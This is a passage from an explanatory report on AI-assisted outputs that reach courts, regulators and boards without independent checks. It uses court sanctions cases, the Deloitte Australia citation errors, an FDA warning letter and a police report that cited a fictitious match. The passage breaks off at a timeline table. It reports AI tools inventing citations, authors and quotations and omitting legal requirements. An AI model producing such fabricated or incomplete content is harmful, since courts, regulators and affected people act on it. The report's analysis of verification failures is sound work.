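# Unverified steps in AI-assisted work that reaches regulators, courts and boards

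## What is an unverified step, and why does the destination of an output matter?

Banks, law firms, government departments and many other organisations now use AI tools to transcribe meetings, search archives, sort correspondence, summarise long files and draft text. Much of this work stays inside the organisation, but some of it ends up in a document that somebody else will act on, such as a regulatory filing, a court brief or a board paper. An AI-assisted workflow is the sequence of steps that turns source material into such a document, with an AI tool doing at least one of them. The destination is the body that receives the document and acts on it.

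A hypothetical insurer must report to its regulator how many complaints it received last year and what caused them. The steps it follows are ordinary. One AI tool transcribes recorded phone calls, a second sorts the calls and letters by cause, and a third produces a one-page summary. An employee pastes the summary into the report, which a director signs. An error can enter at any of these steps, and every later step then uses it as though it were part of the record.

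An independent check compares an output with evidence other than the output itself, and is done by someone or something that did not produce the output and can stop its release. A step is unverified if its output reaches the destination without such a check. This definition deliberately excludes several things that people count as checking. An employee who rereads the summary to see whether it makes sense has no other evidence to compare it with. If she asks the tool whether its summary is correct, the producer is checking its own output. An analyst who compares the summary with the letters a week after the return went out does useful work, but too late to stop the release.

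An unverified step can still produce a correct output. But nobody at the insurer knows whether its summary is correct, and the director's signature gives the regulator the impression that somebody does.

Accountants have arrived at much the same idea. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private-sector body funded by five professional associations in accounting, auditing and finance. It publishes a framework for internal control, meaning the arrangements that help an organisation keep its operations sound, its reports reliable and its conduct within the law. COSO released guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images and code, on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett,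 Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), advises organisations to treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation, rather than as facts to accept by default".

The reason for this principle is how the technology works. COSO had earlier published guidance on software robots that follow fixed rules. Once someone has tested a fixed rule, the same input will keep giving the same result. A generative model is probabilistic, and its output can be wrong even when the wording is confident. COSO cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, but the principle is a sensible default. A sentence from an AI tool may well be right, but it deserves roughly as much trust as one from an unknown informant.

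### Reading, approving, validating and verifying

Organisations tend to put four different activities under the word "review", and only verification is an independent check of the output.

Reading a draft means going through it for sense, tone and consistency. A careful reader of the insurer's summary will notice if the percentages add up to 104, or if the first paragraph contradicts the last. But she can't tell from the summary that the tool put a complaint about mis-selling under "delays", because the summary doesn't include the letter.

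Approving a document means taking responsibility for its release. The director's signature identifies who will answer for the return, but it does not establish that the return is accurate, because a director can sign without checking anything. COSO's guidance makes a related distinction between relying on AI output and merely using it.

Validating a tool means testing it on material for which people already know the right answers. Suppose the insurer ran its sorting tool on 1,000 old letters that staff had sorted by hand, and the tool agreed with the staff on 970 of them. That result is a good reason to use the tool, but it also suggests that the tool will make about 12 mistakes in this year's 400 complaints, and staff can't tell from the test which 12. The 3% error rate may also change, because a new product may bring in kinds of letters that the test didn't cover, and a vendor may update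 the model without much notice. Emett and colleagues list changing data and vendor updates among the things that reduce reliability, and therefore recommend periodic retesting.

Verifying an output means comparing that particular output with its sources. For example, a reviewer reads the complaint letters, decides what each one is about, and checks whether the tool's label matches. If she does this for 50 letters out of 400, she has verified 50 labels and has an estimate of how accurate the other 350 are. The estimate may be good enough for the purpose, but she should record it as an estimate.

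All four activities are worth doing, but harm comes when reading, approval or validation replaces verification. This happens easily because verification is usually the slowest and dullest of the four. A firm can truthfully report that its engineers validated the tool, two managers reviewed the draft and a director approved it, even if nobody compared a single sentence with a source. COSO's guidance uses "validation" for both tests of a system and evidence for an individual output, so a manager who hears that the firm has "validated the AI" would do well to ask which was done.

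### The kinds of error, and which of them a reader can see

How much a plain reading can achieve depends on the error. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | Can a reader see it from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a source, quotation or fact that does not exist | A brief cites a judgment that no court ever gave | Seldom; only if some detail is impossible, such as a date before the court existed |
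| Misrepresentation: a real source cited for something it does not say | A board paper cites a real market study for a growth rate that appears nowhere in it | No |
| Omission | A summary of a safety inspection leaves out the one failed test | No, unless the text promises five findings and lists four |
| Wrong transcription | "We did not approve the loan" becomes "We did approve the loan" | Only if the result makes no sense |
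| Wrong classification | A complaint about mis-selling ends up under "delays" | No |
| Wrong figure | £1.5 million in the accounts becomes £15 million in the filing | Sometimes; a total may fail to add up, or the reader may know the number to be absurd |

A reader who has only the text can catch an error only if it contradicts another part of the document or something she already knows. She will miss any other error, however carefully she reads. An expert catches more errors than a novice because she knows more, but she still can't know what was in a letter she has never seen.

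Generative AI makes this worse in one respect, because a language model produces equally smooth prose whether or not the facts are right. Weak human work often has clumsy sentences or paragraphs that trail off where the writer ran out of knowledge, and experienced managers learn to look for them. Emett and colleagues describe the typical AI failure as plausible but factually incorrect output, and a reader without the sources is judging the output by its plausibility.

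The errors also require different checks. A paralegal can detect a fabricated judgment by looking it up, which may take a minute. To detect a misrepresented one, somebody with some legal training has to open the judgment, locate the passage and understand it, which takes longer. A team that confirms only that every cited source exists will therefore catch fabrications but miss misrepresentations.

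Omission is also awkward to check for, because the checker has to start from the source instead of the summary. Someone who traces each statement in the summary back to its source can do so without error and never find the missing safety test, since the summary doesn't mention it. Somebody has to start from the inspection report, pick out what matters, and see whether the summary includes it. Emett and colleagues name incomplete information and misinterpretation as the hazards of AI summaries, and they advise organisations to assess how complete a summary's coverage is before relying on it. Omission is probably the easiest error in the table to forget, because checkers naturally focus on the words that are there.

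In a workflow with several AI steps, comparing an output with an earlier AI output checks only the later step. If the transcription tool dropped the word "not" from a phone call, a checker who compares the summary with the transcript will find that they agree. The checker would need the recording to find the mistake. COSO's guidance stresses that if controls are weak where data first enters the process, bad data passes to every downstream process and becomes difficult and costly to correct.

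### Why the destination sets the stakes

Suppose the insurer's summary contains the sentence "No customer complained of mis-selling", but two customers did. In an internal note that helps the complaints team plan its week, the sentence does little damage. The team has the letters in the same folder and will open them anyway, and somebody loses an afternoon to the error.

The same sentence can do more harm in the return to the regulator, because the regulator's staff do not have the letters. They may rely on the return and inspect another insurer instead, and the two customers, and any others who bought the same policy, may wait years for redress or never get it. When the letters come to light, the insurer will be found to have made a false statement to its regulator, whether or not anyone meant to. The tool, the text and the chance that the sentence is wrong are the same in both cases, but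 the reader's position is different.

Regulators, courts and boards receive documents largely because they cannot do the underlying work themselves, so they rely on the sender. A regulator can demand records, a judge can look up a case, and the opposing party's lawyers have a strong incentive to check. But rechecking takes time that the recipient often lacks, and people tend to do it after something makes them suspicious, which a fluent and properly signed document does not do. Meanwhile, the recipient acts on the document, sometimes in ways that are hard to reverse. For example, if a board approves an acquisition based on a wrong figure, correcting the figure later will not recover the purchase price.

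The sender also has a duty to the recipient that colleagues do not usually have to each other when they share a working note. This duty varies with the country and the destination. For companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it covers the process as well as the figures. As the SEC set out in an order concerning JPMorgan Chase, regulations under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act require management to evaluate every quarter whether the company's disclosure controls and procedures are effective, and the company must publish management's conclusion in its quarterly filings. When such a company files, it both reports its figures and states that it has a working way of getting them right. An unverified AI step casts doubt on that statement even when the figures are correct.

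The destination is only a rough guide to the stakes, though. An internal note with the wrong dose of a drug can do far more harm than a wrong postcode in a regulatory filing. Emett and colleagues recommend that organisations choose controls by considering the effect of a potential error, how fast the harm can spread and how hard it is to detect. They do not list whether the document leaves the organisation. Destination is still useful because errors in material for regulators, courts and boards tend to have serious effects and be hard to detect, for the reasons above, and because anyone can identify the destination before the work starts.

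Nearly anyone's work can reach a regulator, court or board, because the destination of an output can change. Suppose an employee has an AI tool summarise a file for her own team. Nobody checks the summary, which is reasonable because nothing important depends on it. Three weeks later, a colleague finds it in a shared folder and pastes it into a board paper. Nobody decided to skip a check, because the summary was put to a more serious use only after the point when someone would have chosen how carefully to check it.

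The UK's Department for Transport made this mistake in 2012 without any generative AI. While choosing a company to run trains on the West Coast main line, it wanted bidders' parent companies to commit a loan in case the franchise ran into trouble. To size the loan, officials used a financial model built for internal discussion of a different policy. The model got no extra quality assurance for this new use, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). Its results were in 2010 prices, but officials thought they included inflation, so the figures given to the award committee were too low by nearly half. Sam Laidlaw, who led the subsequent inquiry, found evidence of an internal review but no record of a model audit (Department for Transport, *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*, 2012). He also found that the minister had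 approved the award after receiving written statements that misdescribed how the committee had set the loan. The department discovered the errors only while preparing to defend its decision in court against Virgin, a losing bidder. It then cancelled the competition because of these and other faults in the procurement, and by December the National Audit Office put the cost in staff and advisers at £8.9 million.

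## How have unchecked AI outputs reached courts?

Courts offer the best public record of unverified steps, because opposing parties have every reason to check filings and judges explain in writing what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public list of such rulings since April 2023. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal-technology vendor. It had held about 712 in late December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared.

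### What the count includes and what it misses

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on "hallucinated" material (content made up by a generative model). It leaves out mere allegations, except for some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It also does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Because other people send Charlotin many of the cases, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) warns against treating the list as definitive.

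Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by LawDistrict, another vendor, which found that people without lawyers account for 60% of the US cases. Of the 3,609 errors LawDistrict classified, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were descriptions of real cases that did not match the opinion, and 20% were false quotations. Checking only whether each cited case exists would therefore miss close to half of the recorded errors. The true share of misrepresentation is probably higher than 26%, because a missing case is much easier to notice than a real one described wrongly, and only errors that someone notices are recorded.

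Nobody knows how much goes unnoticed, but a Pennsylvania case gives some idea. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in a company's motion to dismiss, then waited to see how the other side would respond. The opposing lawyers flagged one quotation. In a Connecticut case that Charlotin also records, the opposing party had no lawyer, and the judge remarked that nobody on that side was capable of pointing out the fake citations. Both filings might have passed if the judges had been too busy to check them.

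The list also includes some errors that AI may not have made, because for many entries the court inferred the use of AI from how the errors looked. A Missouri court at first refused to believe an insurer's lawyers who blamed typing mistakes and poor eyesight for the errors in their citations. It later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made them.

It is hard to tell whether the problem is still growing. The database's total will keep rising regardless, because old cases stay on the list and people keep sending in rulings from earlier months. Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating, since the database had 574 US cases for the first half of 2026 against 526 for all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research by a legal scholar in which the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters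 of 2026. Both can be true if the first-quarter number was exceptionally high.

A levelling-off at a high level seems slightly more likely. Late additions will probably raise the figures for the most recent quarters. Rulings also come months after filings, and judges may have stopped writing about errors that seemed remarkable in 2023.

### Five errors, from the tool to the court

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in New York for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later it wrote to the judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in the motion and attached corrections to 21 paragraphs, many of them to page numbers and dates and some to quotations (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The firm learned of the errors from Boies Schiller Flexner, acting on the other side, which had told the court that the motion misquoted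 the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

The firm's lawyers get access to AI tools only after completing two training modules, which instruct them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also requires them to check every AI answer and citation independently, and the firm has a separate procedure for reviewing all legal citations, whether or not AI produced them. In this case the lawyers did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed the errors. The letter does not identify the AI tool or the reason the review failed.

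The letter does contain two clues, however. The review missed mistakes that the firm attributes wholly or partly to people, as well as AI errors. And while the firm tracks and verifies that each lawyer has finished the training, the letter doesn't mention a similar record that anyone has checked a particular filing. Without such a record, the person who files a motion can only assume that the check took place.

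Lawyers at two firms shared the work in Lacey v. State Farm, an insurance dispute in California. According to a 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a lawyer at Ellis George used "various AI tools" to produce an outline for a supplemental brief and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked its legal research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations or otherwise reviewed the research before the brief went to the special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to deal with part of the case.

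Because an outline is not a filing, the person who wrote it could expect the people writing the brief to check it. They had received it as research from a colleague on the same team, and people do not usually redo a colleague's research. The special master struck the briefs and refused any further relief on the question the lawyers had raised, so their clients lost the chance to win that point. He or she also imposed a sanction of $31,100 on the two firms, which Ehrlich (2025), in *AI in the courts*, thought was the largest of its kind up to then.

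Much smaller AI steps can also do damage. When Concord Music and other publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins found a genuine article that supported the testimony of Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist. One of the lawyers gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link, but a false title and false authors. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces the footnote as filed, which credits two named authors with a nonexistent article.

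Latham & Watkins (2025) told the court that its manual citation check had missed the false title and authors, as well as wording errors that the same formatting had introduced into other citations, including the title of the source in the previous footnote. The firm did not explain why. One plausible reason is that a checker who followed the link would have found a real article in the right journal from the right year, and would have seen the error only by comparing the title and names word for word. People also tend to think of formatting as clerical work that doesn't need checking once the research is done.

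The publishers' lawyer raised the citation at a hearing. Anthropic's lawyers appeared surprised, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* (2025), and one of them looked up the declaration on the spot and guessed, correctly, that the study was real and the names were wrong. Latham called it an honest citation mistake. In Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected that a sworn declaration had contained hallucinations, whatever the lawyers called them. Latham has the stronger argument on the substance, because the article existed and anyone could reach it through the link. But Chen had signed a declaration citing a source that nobody could have found by its title or authors, and the publishers were entitled to wonder what else in the declaration came from Claude.

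Judges' offices have made the same mistake. A federal court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order against the state's limits on teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misidentified the parties, quoted invented legislation and relied on declarations from fictitious people. Suspicions arose only after the court issued it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports the court's explanation that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone onto the docket, the official record of the case. If so, the draft skipped a later review that the court had intended.

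The district court called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, disagreed. It set aside the preliminary injunction that had followed and sent the case to a different judge because an observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings. A judge's error is harder to stop than a lawyer's, because an opponent and a judge can read a lawyer's fabricated case before it binds anyone, whereas an order takes effect as soon as the judge issues it. Mississippi is not the only example. Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who used ChatGPT for research and issued a ruling containing two non-existent cases, and Charlotin lists an order that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed over two false quotations.

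The fullest account of how a check fails comes from Leiske v. Kidd, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, because the judge kept asking about it for months. A senior partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, was testing a generative tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments in a brief, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and signed and filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without verifying the authorities himself. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) gives these details in its summary of the court's decision of 13 November. Five days after the filing, the defendants' lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, made-up quotations and baseless legal propositions.

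The partner's side filed a corrected brief the next day. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that counsel had deleted the quotation marks but kept the statements inside them. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, Perconti v. Thornton Oil, for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. Perconti is a real case, but it is about somebody who used corporate funds for his own benefit and doesn't contain that idea. A text search of the opinion would have exposed the false quotation, but not the misrepresentation that replaced it. The opponents noticed anyway and wrote to the court again.

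Other lawyers have mishandled corrections in similar ways. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, opponents could not find decisions the lawyers had cited. The lawyers then submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In Louisiana, according to The Straits Times, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more that were false or misrepresented. The clerk had checked the first draft well, but nobody had checked the revised version before it was filed.

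These five cases show that a firm can have a policy, a training course and a named checker and still cite, in a court filing, a case that nobody has read. They can't show how often citation checks succeed, because an error caught before filing never reaches a judge.

### What courts require of the person who signs

US federal courts deal with these errors mainly under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what lawyers and litigants certify when they present a document to the court. Delaware's Court of Chancery has its own Rule 11. Under the text quoted in Will's order, anyone who presents a filing certifies that its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law", to the best of the person's knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The quoted text does not mention AI or prescribe a method of checking. It can still apply to AI-fabricated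 cases, because the judge in Mata had already held that a fake opinion is not existing law.

Each person who signs a filing remains responsible for its citations. In Lexos Media v. Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in 2026 that all five of one party's lawyers had violated Rule 11(b) by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities, although it released one of them from further sanctions. The Delaware court accepts that senior lawyers routinely and properly leave citation checks to junior staff. But a partner who knows that AI wrote part of a brief must still ensure that someone has reviewed the authorities and that they support the points they are cited for. If nobody has, the partner cannot blame the paralegal, as the partner in Leiske at first tried to do.

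Judges have shown some leniency when sanctioning lawyers for AI errors. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it. Lawyers who admit errors early may still face sanctions, however. When a patent lawyer voluntarily told the same federal court that his use of AI had put multiple errors into a joint brief, Judge Choe-Groves ordered him to explain why she should not sanction him.

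Most of the known fines are small. The lawyers in Mata and their firm paid $5,000, and the partner in Leiske paid $2,500. The Louisiana lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. Legal Cheek puts senior partners' rates at Sullivan & Cromwell above £2,000 an hour, so a fine like the one in Leiske is about what a lawyer at that level charges for an hour. Embarrassment is probably the larger deterrent. LawDistrict found that penalties for similar errors range from a warning to a suspension.

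Law firms have a defence that individual lawyers lack. Under the Delaware rule, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The court did not hold Richards, Layton & Finger responsible because the firm had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023, adopted a policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and trained more than 200 employees. This reasoning is fair to the firm, since one of its partners had bypassed its safeguards. But Sullivan & Cromwell had much the same arrangements, and in both cases the false citations reached the judge. The court still has to deal with the brief, even though a good policy may spare the firm a sanction.

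English courts have reached a similar position on the basis of lawyers' professional duties. The leading case is Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, which the High Court decided in 2025 together with Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank. Counsel in Ayinde had cited fabricated authorities, and the circumstances raised serious questions about whether AI had produced them. Blomfield, in *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence*, reads the ruling as requiring lawyers to verify authorities independently and answer for everything they submit. Ignorance of a tool's limits is no excuse, and lawyers who fail in these duties can face disciplinary action or an order to pay costs. Two years earlier, a tax tribunal had been more lenient with a taxpayer who represented herself. It disregarded the invented cases she cited, accepted that she had not known they were false, and explained how to find real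 ones.

The ruling did not end the problem among English lawyers. Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers* describes Cork v Smith (2026), in which a judge asked the firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to make part of an order it had drafted. Ten days later, the firm replied with what it presented as a quotation from an insolvency rule. The judge looked the rule up and found no such power. When he wrote again, the firm said the wording was a summary conclusion from several sub-rules, which "astonished" him. In Leiske, a false quotation was also described as a paraphrase after somebody challenged it.

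### Would certification rules add anything?

Some courts have begun to require more than a signature on filings. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2026 change to one US state's court rules, No. SC2026-0673, requires filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can impose a similar duty on an individual litigant. After Daniel An filed a motion with false citations, the Delaware Court of Chancery required him to certify his use of AI (*Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*, 2025).

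There is a good argument that this is unnecessary. Every lawyer in the US cases above already owed the court a reasonable inquiry, and judges readily found violations under rules decades older than ChatGPT. In Will's words, a signature on a filing is already "a certification to the tribunal". A lawyer who signs a filing without opening the cases may well sign a second statement in the same way. The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell did not follow a written instruction to check everything, which was at least as strict as any court's. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite courts' standing orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. This is only weak evidence against such measures, because nobody knows how many false citations there would have been without them.

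The argument also concerns lawyers, who are the minority in the US figures. People who represent themselves have probably never heard of Rule 11, and they would not know from the phrase "reasonable inquiry" that they should look up each case in a legal database. A form with a plain question about whether they have found and read every case they cite might well make this clear while they can still fix the problem. For this group, certification is mainly a way to inform people, and it costs the court almost nothing.

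When a rule requires lawyers to certify whether they used AI, honest lawyers may answer wrongly. The Latham lawyer asked Claude to format a footnote, and many lawyers would not think to disclose that. The big legal research databases now contain AI tools, so soon few lawyers may be able to say truthfully that they used no AI. A rule about the authorities cited, like the one in SC2026-0673, avoids this problem because it applies whether or not AI produced the citation.

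The rule's wording leaves a gap. Perconti is a real case, so if "accurately cited" means only that the name, court and page number are right, the corrected brief in Leiske could have satisfied the rule on that citation while still attributing to the case an idea it does not contain. A court could instead read the phrase to cover what the case stands for. It would be safer to state this explicitly, as the Delaware court did when it required authorities to support the propositions for which lawyers cite them. The gap matters because 26% of the recorded errors are misrepresentations of real cases.

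A more useful certificate might draw on what Will ordered the partner to state in July 2026: who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, which tools the checkers used, whether a lawyer verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections made it into the final version. He had to reconstruct all this months after the event. A firm that wrote down the answers before filing would know whether anyone had done the check, which the signing partner in Leiske evidently did not know. Asking for all of this in every case would be excessive, and no court appears to have tried it. But a short statement of who read the authorities, and on what date, would be harder to sign by habit than a general assurance, and it would take about a minute for anyone who had made the inquiry Rule 11 already requires.

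## How have unchecked AI outputs reached regulators and governments?

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up the citations in a court filing. Usually nobody has the same reason to check a consultant's report that a government department has paid for, or safety advice that the police give a council. Errors in such documents may come to light only because the right person happens to read them. Three cases from 2025 are unusually well documented because of freedom of information requests, a factory inspection and an inquiry by MPs. They can't establish how often this happens, but they show fairly precisely where a check was missing.

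### A consultant's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or other obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the framework was working as intended. Part of the job was to compare the system's computer code with the law. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

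The employment department had considered the use of AI with some care. Deloitte (2025) described the process in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which wanted to know what had gone wrong. Deloitte had submitted a proposal setting out the tools, the risks and ways to reduce them. The employment department assessed it and agreed that Deloitte could analyse the code with ChatGPT-based tools, under the employment department's own licence and on its own cloud account.

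The errors in the citations came from a different use of AI. Just before issuing the documents, Deloitte's team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, for two of what the letter calls "publishing related tasks". The team entered the full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked AI to complete the citations according to a style guide. It also had AI shorten an existing summary of a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. The department had agreed to the use of AI only for the code analysis.

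Both tasks sound clerical, like the footnote formatting that Anthropic's lawyers had Claude do, but completing a citation is riskier than formatting one. Formatting only rearranges existing details. To complete a citation, a language model must supply missing ones, and it can invent a plausible title as easily as it can give the real one. Deloitte's staff may not have thought of tidying the footnotes as a use of AI to propose to the client.

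A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department and Deloitte on 22 August. The department's deputy secretary forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*). The questions concerned four sources. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither and that they did not exist. The report cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist.

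The remaining source was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte used it to justify a point about software architecture, but the article argues against placing excessive conditions on social security. If so, the citation would not support the point even with the correct title.

Deloitte gave two different accounts of how the AI output was checked. In the September letter, it told the Department of Finance that its staff had been trained to review all AI output against source materials, and that they had reviewed this output as trained, correcting some errors but missing others. On 14 October, the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the head of the employment department and accepted in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

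The apology is easier to believe than the September account. Gorton wrote it against the firm's interest after a full internal review, and it fits the errors better. A reviewer who tried to check the citations against the two books would have discovered at the first attempt that the books did not exist. Even comparing the citations with the source list that the team had given the tool should have exposed the two books, unless they were already on the list. Perhaps somebody only read through the finished citations and corrected the ones that looked odd. That would make the September account true in a weak sense, but Deloitte's description suggested that the citations had been verified.

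Deloitte and the employment department also disagreed about what Deloitte had admitted. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of "the nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw replied on 8 September that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately for poorly transcribed citations, but had never told the employment department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement in writing and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI.

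Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report and a shorter accompanying statement of assurance. On 26 September the firm sent Rishniw new versions with a list of the changes. It had corrected the footnotes and references, revised the summary of the Amato case, which had also contained errors, and edited the grammar and structure. It had added a disclosure of AI use to the report's methodology sections. According to the list, though, this disclosure covered the approved code-analysis tools and not the late citation work that had caused the problems.

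The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replaced the July report on its website with the new version. Its notice mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but not that the account of a court case had also been wrong.

Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings. This may well be true of the code analysis, which presumably did not depend on academic books. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and it now had to rely on the firm that made the errors to say the findings were still sound. The review by Deloitte's own chief risk officer was independent only of the team that wrote the report.

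### AI-written procedures at a drug manufacturer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues warning letters to companies that seriously violate its rules. On 2 April 2026 it sent one to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building in October 2025, and the company had released its products without testing them for microbes. It had also used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

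A specification sets out what a drug must contain and how pure it must be. A master production record is roughly the recipe workers follow for each batch, so an error in it can affect every batch. These documents can reach the regulator even if the company never submits them, because inspectors can ask for them when they visit.

US manufacturing rules require a drug company to have a quality unit, which decides whether materials, procedures and finished drugs are acceptable. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), this unit is responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, so it already has the legal power to stop a bad document before the factory uses it.

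The FDA told Purolea that a company may use AI to help write documents but must review them for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules. It treated the failure to do so as a violation of an existing rule, 211.22(c). If Purolea starts making drugs again, an authorised person from the quality unit will have to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" used for this kind of work.

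The word "recommendations" extends the duty beyond proofreading, probably because of what happened with process validation, in which a manufacturer shows that its process reliably produces a drug that meets the specification. Purolea had distributed its drugs without this validation, which the FDA considers a requirement of 21 CFR 211.100. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

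This was an omission, so Purolea's quality unit could have checked every sentence of the AI-written procedures against the regulations and still missed it. The FDA does not point to any false statements in those documents. To find the omission, a reviewer would have had to check whether each requirement in the regulations appeared in the procedures.

Such a reviewer also needs to know the regulations from a source other than the AI tool. Purolea appears to have relied on its AI agent both to write the procedures and to tell it what the law required. A person who had learned the rules only from that agent could have read the procedures carefully and approved them, and their signature would have added almost nothing. The FDA advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation.

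The case is mainly evidence of how the FDA applies its existing rules to AI. It is weak evidence that AI makes drugs less safe, because the company had insects in its factory and did no microbial testing, and better documents would not have solved those problems.

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* reports that the letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, but does not name the other three. Asa Waldstein, the founder of a compliance firm, wrote in his own commentary that it was the first to go into detail about good practice and possible flaws when companies use AI in quality systems. It is therefore reasonable to call it the first detailed letter on that subject, but wrong to call it the first FDA warning letter about AI.

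### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other bodies discuss the safety of events, had advised the club to give them no tickets. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, whose written report to the group referred to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and the reference to it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

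It is easy to conclude that an AI error caused the ban, and the headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the decision. The dates do not support this. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reconstructed the events from about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings. MPs investigated as well, and Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds some details about where the police got their information. Together they give this sequence:

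| Date in October 2025 | What the police gave the group | Was it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | An oral briefing | Broadly, apart from a discrepancy about burned flags |
| 10 October | A letter to the group's chair | No; it contained false claims about disorder in Amsterdam, and some of its information came from an AI search |
| 16 October | A second oral briefing, at the meeting where the group decided on the ban | It did not repeat the letter's errors or mention the West Ham match |
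| 24 October | A written report, for a fresh look at the decision | No; it repeated errors from the letter and added others, including the West Ham match |

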